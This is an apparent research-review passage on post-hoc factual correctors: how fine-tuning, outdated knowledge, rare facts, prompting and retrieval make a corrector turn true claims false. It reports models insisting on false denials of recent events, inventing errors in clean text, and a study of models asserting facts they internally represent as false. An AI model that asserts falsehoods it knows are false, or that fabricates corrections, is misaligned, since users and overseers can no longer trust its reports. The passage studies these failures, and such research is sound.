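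Some later work trains correctors directly on factual accuracy, but gives them documents to work from. *FAITH* (2026) describes a model trained to keep or rewrite another model's answer using retrieved passages. It uses the term "misleading override" for cases where the trained model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A 5-billion-parameter Granite corrector also works from evidence. Neither shows what training can do for a small model that works from memory alone.

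### Training on facts the corrector doesn't have

Suppose someone wants to train a corrector to fix facts from memory. One of the triples changes Teixeira's citizenship date from November 2023 to November 2020. If the model has already stored the correct date, it can learn to check answers against its stored facts. Otherwise, it can lower its loss only by memorising this date or by learning to replace dates more often in general, and only the second carries over to new answers.

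Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what unfamiliar facts do to a model that answers questions. They first asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question many times, with varied prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at other questions. Their fitted relation is

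accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned to reproduce, each as a share of all the training examples. A model that has learned a wholly known training set would score about 44%, and one that has learned an even mixture about 36%.

Training on unknown facts alone also made the model worse at questions it had previously answered reliably. It still answered 95.6% of them correctly after brief training, but 55.8% after fifty passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the harm. Aligner's three passes may have been few enough to limit the problem, although the models and training settings differ too much to be sure.

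Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer open models. After learning 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, Qwen 2.5 scored about 15 points lower on other facts it had known well. They attribute this mainly to interference between similar names. The model began to make mistakes about real cities when the new facts were about invented places with city-like names, but it forgot almost nothing when the new names were random strings, even after a million facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that training on new individuals quickly erodes knowledge of old ones, and that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helps.

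A corrector trained on unfamiliar corrections could therefore lose some of the knowledge it needs to judge claims. It could also learn a bad default response to claims it can't judge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar example, so it learns the "blind guess" that works best across all of them. They say it then gives that guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

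In an experiment with Llama 2 7B, when the answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in training were always B or C, the model drifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions. When those training answers were "I don't know" instead, the model increasingly said that it didn't know. Giving the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions didn't teach it to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

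The experiment closest to a corrector used models that judge whether an answer is correct. The judge learned to accept unfamiliar answers if all the unfamiliar answers in training were true, and to reject them if all were false. A corrector also rewrites answers, but it is reasonable to infer that the same thing would happen to one because the training works in much the same way.

Suppose that the reference corrections change 40% of the claims a corrector has never learned, and that it picks up exactly that rate as its default. Out of 1,000 unfamiliar claims from a generator with 95% precision, it would rewrite 400, of which 380 were true. Hardly any of its replacements would be right, since it doesn't know the facts. (If it always took the likelier option instead of choosing at random, it would leave all 1,000 alone, but it would rewrite all of them once the training rate passed 50%.)

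It therefore matters whose mistakes the corrector trains on. Aligner's original answers came from models that were weak even by the standards of the time. Such models are often wrong about obscure subjects, so a corrector trained on thorough factual corrections of their answers would learn to distrust obscure claims. If it then corrected a stronger model, most of those claims would be true. Aligner itself may have largely avoided this problem because the models that edited its training answers were instructed not to add outside information, so few of their corrections would have taught it new facts.

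Kang and colleagues deliberately built a judge that gave low scores to unfamiliar claims, and used it to train a model that writes biographies and plot summaries. The share of true facts reached 64% for biographies and 80% for plots, compared with 53% and 54% with an ordinary judge. The model learned to leave out unfamiliar claims, and lost little by doing so. Leaving them out is safer than replacing them with guesses, as a corrector might.

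The obvious remedy is to ask the untrained corrector each question, using Gekhman and colleagues' method, and keep a factual correction only if the corrector already knows the fact. Where it doesn't, the reference could be a copy of the original claim. The copy warm-up would then teach the model when to copy as well as how to copy.

Restricting which parameters can change may also help. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which control how a model relates the words of a text to one another. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% of its old ones, compared with 78% under ordinary training. That suits a corrector, which has to learn how to edit but doesn't need new facts. For models that do need new facts, penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Both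 remedies also worked on general instruction data, where most of the factual content is implicit. None of these tests involved a model rewriting answers.

### Retraining the generator on corrected answers

Corrected answers can also be used to train the generator. Ji and colleagues did this with Alpaca2-7B over three rounds. In each round, Aligner rewrote the generator's answers, and they then trained it to prefer the rewrites to its own answers. The generator became safer, and its helpfulness rose every round.

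They also trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on answers corrected by the 7B and 13B Aligners. Training the models to imitate the corrected answers improved both helpfulness and harmlessness at every size. Training on preferences was less reliable. It made Alpaca-7B much safer, but cut its helpfulness score by 39% with one method and 51% with another, because the model gave cautious answers with little content. According to the notes on these results, Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers used to train all the models. The 70-billion-parameter model was therefore learning facts from a much smaller model, and neither score would have shown how that affected its accuracy.

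Ji and colleagues present this as a form of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. They cite Burns and colleagues, who found gains from such training in language classification, chess puzzles and scoring answers. They also warn that the strong model may imitate the weak one's mistakes. The hopeful explanation for the gains is that weak labels draw out an ability the strong model already has. That could work for honesty or tone, where the generator mainly needs to learn what people want. It is harder to see how it would work for a date, since a wrong label doesn't draw out the correct answer, and the generator may already have had the right date.

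Whether retraining improves accuracy depends first on whether the corrected answers are more accurate than the originals. At the rates used earlier, correction would lower the precision of the training answers from 95% to 91.75%. An error the generator learns can also reappear in any later answer on the subject, and the corrector would be less likely to catch it because it would match the corrector's own answer.

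Training a knowledgeable generator on a weaker model's wrong corrections could also make it misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to assert false facts and used a probe of their internal states to measure how strongly they still represented the true ones. The models that kept representing the truth while asserting the falsehood were the most misaligned, and those that had fully adopted the false fact were the least. The generator could resemble the models that kept representing the truth, since it often knows the fact that the corrector got wrong. However, the experiments used deliberately false facts, and a training set with a few wrong corrections among many good ones may do much less harm.

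## How a rewrite turns a true claim into a false one

A damage rate measures how often a corrector turns true claims into false ones, but it doesn't show why. The reason matters because a newer corrector would avoid some of these errors and a different prompt would avoid others, while one kind becomes more common as models learn more.

### Outdated knowledge

In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, a journalist at Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen." According to the Columbia Journalism Review, that version of ChatGPT had no training data from after September 2024. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then blamed the confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". That week, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT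 5.2 why María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize, and it made a false claim about the award and then insisted on it (*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, 2026).

Suppose a generator trained in mid-2026 mentions Maduro's capture, and a corrector trained in 2024 checks the answer. The claim is dramatic and specific, and it contradicts the corrector's training data, so it looks like a typical fabrication. The corrector might change it to say that Maduro is still in office. It could make the same mistake with less dramatic facts, such as a company's new chief executive or a broken sports record.

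ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff can't fully explain its denial. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that ChatGPT's later answers weren't consistently out of date, and Marcus notes that Claude and Google got the news right. ChatGPT could have searched the web, unlike a corrector working from memory.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on labeling claims true, false or unknown. GPT-4o's macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on true and on false claims, was 70.1 on claims from before 2024 and 48.7 on claims from 2025. On a second measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, its score fell from 0.41 to −0.02. GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 29% of the 2025 claims, up from 7.5% for the older ones. A safe corrector should answer "unknown" more often when it knows less, but GPT-4o didn't do so often enough. The macro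 F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, fell less, from 72.9 to 64.4. The 2025 claims may also have been harder for other reasons, and *RealFactBench* doesn't report results for true and false claims separately, so it doesn't show how often models label true claims false.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, found a smaller drop on about 20,000 Chinese claims, roughly half of them true. Average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before each model's cutoff and 70.4% on later ones.

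Guo and colleagues' scores by topic allow a rough estimate of how often models rejected true claims. If their F1 score measures success at finding misinformation, as seems likely from the numbers, GPT-4o rejected about 34% of the true claims about society and 15% of those about health. The much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B accepted nearly all the society claims, so it rejected under 2% of the true ones but caught only about 14% of the false ones. These scores don't fit Guo and colleagues' statement that small models tend to call most claims misinformation. The society claims depend heavily on recent events, but they include some from before the cutoff, so outdated knowledge is probably only part of the reason for GPT-4o's rejections.

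A few claims about recent events can make correction harmful. Suppose 5% of a generator's true claims concern events after the corrector's cutoff, and the corrector makes 34% of those false. Its damage rate is then 1.7%, even if it makes no other mistakes. That exceeds the break-even rate of about 1.6% for a generator with 95% precision and a corrector with a 30% repair rate.

Models could reduce this damage by recognising their knowledge cutoff, but they usually don't mention it. Guo and colleagues gave each model 200 time-sensitive claims and found that 75% of their explanations contradicted the facts. On average, the models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time, although Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time.

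Even researchers can misjudge claims whose truth changes over time. Guo and colleagues give "The current president is Joe Biden" as an example of outdated information in 2024, when Biden was still president. To prevent such mistakes, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) judges each claim as of a stated date. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" might be true in January 2025 and false a year later. Without a date, a study could count a corrector's outdated edit as a correction, or a proper update as an error.

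Telling the corrector today's date may not be enough to correct its sense of the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this sense by asking models what year it was and by giving them phrases such as "In 2022 there" to see whether they continued with "was" or "will". Across thirteen models without chat training, the year at which the tense changed was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but it moved the change of tense to the right year only 1.7% of the time.

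A corrector could say, correctly, that it is 2026 and still treat 2026 as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested verb tenses, not judgments about facts, so this is only a possible explanation for false denials.

The above applies to a corrector that never learned the newer fact. A corrector that has learned it may accept both the old and new versions, which leaves errors in place but does less damage.

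### Rare facts

A corrector can also make a true claim false when the fact has never changed. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a small club in Manchester. A model that has read little about the band but a lot about Manchester's music scene might "correct" this to the Haçienda, a far more famous club in the same city. A reader who half remembers the story may find the error more convincing than the truth.

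This happens because a language model writes whatever its training makes likely. That is the true name if the model has seen the fact often, but otherwise it is a name that often appears in similar sentences. The corrector then treats a mismatch between its guess and the generator's name as evidence of an error, even though this evidence is weaker for rarer facts.

No study seems to have directly measured how the damage rate varies with how well known the subject is. The closest substitute comes from Zhang and Shrestha's study, where the weaker reviewers' damage rate was about 14% on questions they had got wrong when working alone and 4.5% on the rest. At those rates, a corrector that would get 90% of a generator's true claims right on its own would make 5.4% of them false, and one that would get only 40% right would make 10% false. The questions covered maths, coding and reasoning as well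 as general knowledge, so the rates for names and dates could be quite different.

### The instruction to correct

A model asked to find errors may report many that aren't there. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes asking GPT-4 to list the factual errors in a set of emails. The researchers checked the list by hand and confirmed only one in five of the reported errors.

The clearest test is to give a corrector error-free text. In a study of professional Chinese writing, *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in some paragraphs, left others clean, and asked models to proofread them all. The table shows how many edits the models made per 100 characters when working from memory.

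| | Language and factual errors | Factual errors only | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, edited clean text about as often as text full of mistakes. The larger models made fewer edits when there was less to fix, but still edited clean text more than Qwen3-4B did. At these rates, DeepSeek would make two unnecessary edits in a paragraph of average length (about 466 characters), and Qwen3-4B would make one.

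Most of these edits may have left the facts alone. Kai and colleagues say that models often changed the style of clean text and justified this by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard". But rewriting any sentence can accidentally change a fact. *FactCorrector*'s test on true claims is more worrying, because most of the revisions made from memory changed the claim's meaning.

When a paragraph contained a factual error, few of the edits fixed it. Qwen3-4B fixed 7% of the errors, and 7% of its edits to these paragraphs matched the reference correction. GLM-4.7 fixed 38% of the errors, and 24% of its edits matched. The marking was strict, so some acceptable edits counted as wrong.

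A good generator's answers probably contain far fewer errors than these test paragraphs, which averaged 49 per 10,000 characters. When Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on published professional writing, they confirmed an average of only about four errors per 10,000 characters. The real number was probably higher, since the products must have missed some. On text with so few errors, unnecessary edits would outnumber useful ones by much more than they did in the test paragraphs.

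A second pass over the same text can add unnecessary edits. Kai and colleagues also let the models search for evidence, and had them either fix language and facts in one pass or fix the language first and the facts in a second pass. On clean text, Kimi-K2.5 made 0.30 edits per 100 characters with one pass and 0.68 with two.

The habit of changing correct claims can come from training data as well as from prompts. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) criticises an earlier version of the task for requiring systems to alter claims that already agreed with the evidence, because of how the data was collected. A corrector trained on such examples doesn't learn to leave correct claims unchanged.

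More neutral wording may help. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had made up supporting facts. When they changed the claims to say that the event had not happened, GPT-4o still made things up in 93% of its responses, and 57% of its explanations switched to agree with the new version. When they turned the claims into questions, only 14% of the responses contained invented facts. Some of that improvement must be due to chance, because they had picked claims on which GPT-4o had already failed, but its verdicts clearly depended partly on how a claim was phrased. Asking a corrector when Teixeira became a citizen could therefore be safer than asking it what is wrong with the date.

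### Partial edits

Claims in an answer often depend on one another. Suppose an answer correctly says that Glover Teixeira won the UFC title in 2021 and lost it the following year. If a corrector changes 2021 to 2019 and leaves the rest, both claims become false, because "the following year" now means 2020.

A correct repair can also make an answer contradict itself, as when it fixes a wrong birth year but not the age calculated from it. The age was already wrong, so this doesn't raise the damage rate, but a reader can no longer tell which number to believe. A corrector that checks extracted claims one at a time is especially likely to make partial edits because it doesn't check how the claims relate to each other.

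In another kind of partial edit, the corrector fixes the wording but leaves the factual error in place. Kai and colleagues give the example of a medical note with a misspelled diagnosis. Models often corrected the spelling to "urethritis" even though the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. The diagnosis was already wrong, but correcting the spelling removed a visible sign that the note needed checking. Even reference corrections can have this fault. One Chinese dataset corrects a garbled sentence about the US Constitution to call it a "flexible" constitution, although scholars usually classify it as rigid.

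*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models change a name in one place but not in another. The study replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones and asked models to summarise or rephrase the altered texts. In one version of the rephrasing test, GPT-4o's output contained the original name for 4.2% of the replacements. In almost half of those cases, the output also contained the false name.

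Besides making partial edits, models sometimes openly corrected the text, for example by writing that Mount Everest, "not Kilimanjaro", is the world's highest mountain. In other cases they treated the two names as separate people or things and made up a connection between them.

### Lost content

A corrector that has low confidence in a claim can make it vaguer instead of replacing it. "He became an American citizen in November 2020" becomes "He later became an American citizen." The new sentence is true but no longer gives the date. If the generator had written 2023, the same edit would have removed an error. A corrector without the correct date can't tell whether it is removing an error or a correct detail.

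Guo and colleagues saw something similar when models explained their verdicts. Models that lacked the relevant facts sometimes made vague statements instead, such as "There have been many advancements in space exploration." Saying too little was the main flaw in about 9% of the 4,891 flawed explanations. The models also often gave cautious, vague answers about everyday matters but missed financial scams and dangerous health claims.

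Blurring can raise factual precision in the same way as deletion, so a corrector trained to raise precision could learn to write vaguely.

Measuring the loss is difficult. Li and colleagues counted how often neither the original name nor its false replacement appeared in the output. When GPT-4o rephrased texts with instructions to preserve their meaning, this happened for 44% of names across whole documents, but for only about 6% in each part when the beginning, middle and end were tested separately. Three parts with rates of about 6% can't combine to give 44%, so at least one of these figures must reflect how the names were chosen or matched. An exact search for a name also counts "the IBM researchers" as a loss if the original said "International Business Machines". A fair measure would test whether a reader could still learn the fact from the new text.

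### Unwanted truth

Sometimes a corrector makes an answer false by inserting a true fact. Li and colleagues illustrate what they call harmful factuality with an essay in which a student calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If a teacher asks for a summary and a model writes "The student describes Confucius as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period," the model has corrected the history but misreported the essay, and the teacher would never learn that the student had made a mistake.

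A post-hoc corrector risks making a true claim false whenever an answer reports what someone else said. If a lawsuit contains the wrong date for a contract, an accurate quotation has to include that date, and correcting it would misrepresent the lawsuit. The corrector needs to check whether the quoted date matches the one in the lawsuit, which it can't do without the document.

Li and colleagues chose some of the false names in their texts because a language model represents them similarly to the originals, and got the others by asking GPT-4o for plausible substitutes. The reported rates look low because most summaries left out both the false and the original name. The table instead counts only summaries that contain at least one of the two names, and shows the share in which the model replaced the false name with the original.

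| Model | Similar words | Plausible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 5% |

Among each company's models, the larger ones restored the original name more often. Li and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more likely to use it, even unprompted. The plausible substitutes were harder to detect, which may be why even GPT-4.1 restored the original name in only about one in eight of those cases. Some of the similar words may have been odd enough for a model to detect the error from context alone.

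Models were also more likely to correct names that were central to the text, which are the names readers are most likely to rely on. For names important enough to appear in a summary of the original, GPT-4o restored the true name in 43% of the cases where its own summary contained either the true name or its replacement.

Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text and no internal knowledge roughly halved the rate. A corrector working from memory can't follow that instruction and still correct claims, because it has only its internal knowledge to check them against. But it could leave alone anything the answer attributes to a source, if it can recognise indirect reports as well as quotations.

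### Which routes depend on knowing less

A corrector can turn a true claim into a false one when its knowledge is outdated or the fact is rare, because it lacks information that the generator has. A newer training cutoff would fix most of the outdated knowledge, even in a small model. Rare facts are a more lasting problem because newer small models store about as few facts as older ones of the same size.

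The instruction to correct, partial edits and lost content would affect any corrector, though a less knowledgeable one has more occasion to delete or blur claims because it can't confirm as many of them. Knowing less offers some protection only against unwanted truth. A corrector that doesn't know when the contract was signed has less reason to change the date given in the lawsuit. If it changes the date anyway, it will probably both misquote the lawsuit and get the signing date wrong.

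A corrector's ignorance does harm only when it leads the corrector to reject a true claim. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B knew far less than GPT-4o but rejected far fewer true claims, though it also missed most of the false ones. More knowledge would not be enough by itself, because a corrector that knew every true claim in the answer could still spoil some of them. If it did so as often as Zhang and Shrestha's weaker reviewers spoiled right answers to questions they had themselves got right, its damage rate would be almost three times the break-even rate of 1.6%.

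## Correcting from retrieved evidence

A corrector that doesn't know when Glover Teixeira became an American citizen can look up the date on his Wikipedia page and compare it with the date in the answer. This requires reading comprehension rather than recall, and a small model can sometimes understand a passage as well as a large one.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured how much a document improves a small model's answers. (This is a different Li from the one who measured how factual knowledge grows with model size.) Li trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read articles on medical trials and decide whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. With the article, the model answered 92.7% of 1,218 questions correctly. Without it, the model got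 51.6%, not far above the 42.1% it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

Gemma 4 31B, which is almost eight times as large, got 87.5% with the same text. Gemma was not trained for the task and ran with its reasoning switched off, so the comparison shows only that a trained small reader can beat an untrained large one. Still, the small model correctly answered 100 questions (8.2% of the total) that Gemma got wrong. The headroom over larger models was only about 3% when Goel and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues had small models work from memory.

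### Split, search, compare, edit

The usual method goes back to RARR, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Li and Flanigan (2025) describe it in *RAC*, a model writes several questions about each sentence of an answer, looks each one up with a search engine and revises the text after each result. Every revision builds on the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. CRITIC, a later system, also works in rounds, each with a new search and revision.

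Li and Flanigan's own system, RAC, searches only once per answer. It would handle the Teixeira answer as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into its six atomic claims.
2. A search engine looks up the original question, and a program trims the results to a length the model can read.
3. The model compares each claim with the retrieved pages and labels it true, false or not mentioned. Here it should label the citizenship date false.
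4. The model corrects the false claims from the pages, then revises the original answer to match the corrected list.

If T, F and N are the sets of claims labelled true, false and not mentioned, the list that guides the final revision is

C = T ∪ {correct(s) : s in F} ∪ N

So claims stay in the answer if the pages don't mention them. Li and Flanigan also tried dropping such claims, but got worse results in early tests.

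A model that has just read a page may be tempted to rewrite the whole answer around it, so some systems build in a preference for small edits. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, hide phrases that might be wrong and have a model fill the gaps from the evidence. They then choose among the resulting versions with the score

λ × (support from the evidence) + (1 − λ) × (overlap with the original claim)

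where λ is between 0 and 1. The original claim is one of the candidates, and its overlap with itself is perfect, so an edit wins only if the evidence supports it enough to make up for the words it changes. With λ at 0.5, for example, an edit with an overlap of 0.9 needs a support score more than 0.1 higher than the original's.

### Answers that were already good

Li and Flanigan reran the older systems with the same search results as RAC. The table gives the percentage of biography claims that Wikipedia supports, first for biographies the generator wrote without the retrieved documents, then for those it wrote with them.

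| Corrector | GPT-3.5, from memory | GPT-3.5, with documents | GPT-4o, from memory | GPT-4o, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| RAC | 88.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |

RAC added over nine points to the biographies GPT-3.5 wrote from memory, but almost nothing to those it wrote with documents. RARR lowered the scores of the biographies written with documents by eight points, so a corrector can do harm even when it has the right page. GPT-3.5 did better when it had the documents from the start than when RAC corrected its biographies afterwards, although GPT-4o didn't. Anyone who can give the generator the documents should probably try that before adding a corrector.

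The scoring favors all the correctors. Li and Flanigan searched for each person's Wikipedia page, and the scoring also used Wikipedia, so a corrector that copied an error from the page would have got credit for it.

They also tested whether small models could do the correcting. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote biographies from memory. Either the same model or GPT-3.5 then used the page to correct each biography. The correcting model either rewrote every claim that looked wrong in one step, or labelled the claims first and corrected only those labelled false.

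| Generator | Uncorrected | Same model, one step | GPT-3.5, one step | Same model, labels first | GPT-3.5, labels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 50.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 68.2 |

Two of the three small models did better than GPT-3.5 when they corrected the claims in one step. But when they had to label the claims first, they didn't correct most of the false ones.

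That caution helped when the answers were already mostly accurate. When Llama 2 7B corrected biographies it had written using documents, the one-step method lowered precision from 90.2% to 81.4%, while labelling first raised it slightly, to 90.7%. When GPT-3.5 corrected the same biographies, precision stayed at 90.2% with the one-step method and rose to 91.5% with labelling first. These small models could therefore copy facts from a page but were poor at judging which claims needed correcting.

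### Training small models to check

Small models can learn to judge claims against a source. MiniCheck (2024) was an early example, and Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) still use it for comparison in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They had seven open models read other models' answers alongside the source documents. They recorded the seven models' internal activity, including how strongly each word of an answer drew on the source, and trained a classifier to recognise unsupported answers from it.

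The seven readers ranged from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, but their scores on one set of answers ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing would give 0.5. Size may matter a little more than this suggests, because one of the signals came from a separate detector that all the readers shared. In a medical test, where Singh and colleagues think background knowledge helped, scores rose from 0.952 for a 1.4-billion-parameter reader to 0.990 for one with 7 billion.

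On documents unlike those in training, the readers' balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with MiniCheck's 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims that a verifier judges correctly. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to training with shorter documents. A generator with 95% precision makes 50 false claims in every 1,000. A verifier that judged 75% of both true and false claims correctly would flag about 38 of those 50, but also about 238 of the 950 true claims. With 93% accuracy on each kind, it would flag about 47 false claims and still flag about 67 true ones.

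False alarms do less harm when a corrector works from retrieved evidence than when it works from memory. If it wrongly doubts a correct date but takes the replacement from a page that gives the right one, it will probably write the same date again.

Even with documents, a strong generator's errors may be harder to detect than a weaker one's. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used a detector based on another model's internal states to check answers from six generators, without adjusting it for any of them. The detector scored 0.866 on answers from two proprietary models and 0.913 on answers from four open ones. However, the paper attributes the difference to the generators' rates of unsupported answers, which ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%.

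A small model can also get the gist of a document but miss which treatment had which effect. When Li swapped the two treatments in each question, "increased" should have become "decreased" and vice versa, but the 4-billion-parameter model reversed its answer only 67% of the time. A corrector with this weakness might accept the claim that drug A worked better than drug B when the article reports the opposite.

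Larger models seem to have a bigger advantage in rewriting than in detecting errors. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) planted errors in answers about financial documents and trained small models to find and fix them. Two models with about 4 billion parameters scored 88.3 and 89.7 out of 100 at detecting whether a passage contained an error, close to the 90.3 of OpenAI's o3, which had no such training. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right. After the small models' edits, 69% to 78% of the facts in the passages agreed with the documents, depending on which model did the scoring, compared with 90% to 95% after o3's edits and 85% to 91% after those of a 14-billion-parameter model. Only about 40% of the facts were right before editing, so the test provides little evidence of how these editors would treat a good answer.

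### How FactCorrector works

*FactCorrector*, which IBM researchers presented at a conference in July 2026, combines these steps in a more elaborate system. Its tests are especially useful because they include true claims that needed no correction and answers that were already fairly accurate.

The system splits an answer into claims and searches Google separately for each one. It keeps the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters from each page. For every pairing of a claim with a page, and of one page with another, a model then estimates the probability that one supports or contradicts the other. An answer with 20 claims and 60 different pages needs 1,200 comparisons between claims and pages, plus those between pages.

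A program combines these estimates in a graphical model, which represents how the probability of each statement depends on the others. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a page from a reliable source starts at 0.99. After taking all the links into account, the program labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5 and false if it is below. A claim with no linked page stays at 0.5, and the program labels it unverified.

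If the answer's precision is below a chosen threshold, a model rewrites it. The model receives the false claims and the pages linked to them, and is told to remove unverified claims that the evidence can't settle. The system then scores the new version and keeps it only if its precision is higher. It repeats the process until the answer passes the threshold or stops improving.

### A hundred claims that needed no correction

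For the test on true claims, the researchers took 100 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and supplied one supporting and one contradicting document for each. Another model judged whether each claim kept its meaning after correction. The table shows how often claims did so, and adds two models to the results given earlier.

| Model doing the correcting | From memory | Documents, no check | RAC | FactCorrector |
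|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 6% | 77% | 60% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 17% | 13% | 73% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30% | 10% | 87% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37% | 19% | 89% | 66% |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 40% | 29% | 84% | 97% |

The prompt for correcting from memory included an instruction not to copy the original answer. That is strange when the original may be right, and it must explain part of the low figures. A change in meaning also doesn't necessarily make an answer false. For example, the judge was instructed to count "She bought a car yesterday" as a change from "She bought a red car yesterday".

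All five models preserved even fewer claims when they used documents without a check than when they relied on memory. The prompt for this method included an instruction to reflect contradictions among the documents, and one document for each claim was false. A worked example in the prompt ends with "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." Many of the changed claims may therefore have become vague or hedged rather than false.

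*FactCorrector*'s rewriting prompt contains the same example and the same instruction not to copy. FactCorrector probably preserved far more claims because it rewrites an answer only after the assessment finds a problem. The best result came from Granite 4.0 Tiny, the smallest of the five models, which suggests a model can do this job without knowing much. But even FactCorrector changed between 3% and 40% of the true claims. If most of those changes had introduced errors, all five models would exceed the break-even damage rate of 1.6% from the earlier example of a generator with 95% precision. Ordinary searches should do less damage because they won't return a false document for every claim.

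### Correcting a 70-billion-parameter model's history answers

Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers to 200 questions from a history forum on Reddit. Each of four models then corrected the answers and scored the results, using Google searches. The text of *FactCorrector* puts the original precision at typically over 89%, but only two of the four models scored it that high. The last column shows the same four models' scores for a trained corrector with 5 billion parameters. I calculated these scores from the average relative changes in precision, so they are approximate.

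| Model that scored the answers | Before | From memory | RAC | FactCorrector | 5B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 88% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 89% | 84% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 84% | 82% | 84% | 87% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 42% | 77% | 67% | 52% |

Granite 4.0 Small has 32 billion parameters and is probably less knowledgeable than the Llama model it was correcting. Its corrections lowered precision by five points without retrieved evidence and raised it by one point with FactCorrector, which corrects from retrieved evidence. The evidence prevented most of the harm but didn't improve the answers much. ChatGPT's biographies had more errors to begin with (56% to 72% precision), and FactCorrector raised their precision by 18 to 26 points.

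The large loss with gpt-oss-120b came at least partly from claims the model added. When it corrected from memory, the average answer grew from 18 claims to 42. Precision was 42%, so about 24 of those claims lacked support, more than the original answer's total. Some of the unsupported new claims may have been true, since the score counts a claim as wrong if the search finds no support for it.

The 5-billion-parameter corrector is the closest match to a weak model correcting a strong one. The researchers trained it on about 14,000 answers corrected by FactCorrector, so it learned from corrections based on evidence, but *FactCorrector* doesn't specify whether it also receives documents when it runs. The corrector didn't improve the history answers on any of the four scorers, and two showed a clear loss. It also shortened the answers by two or three claims on average. Multiplying the average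 number of claims by the average precision suggests that answers lost roughly two to four supported claims on average.

The same corrector raised precision, according to all four scorers, on new answers of the kind it had trained on. Half of those answers contained deliberate errors, so training on such answers may have taught the corrector to expect more errors than a good generator makes. The same could happen to a corrector trained like Aligner.

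### A system that marks its own work

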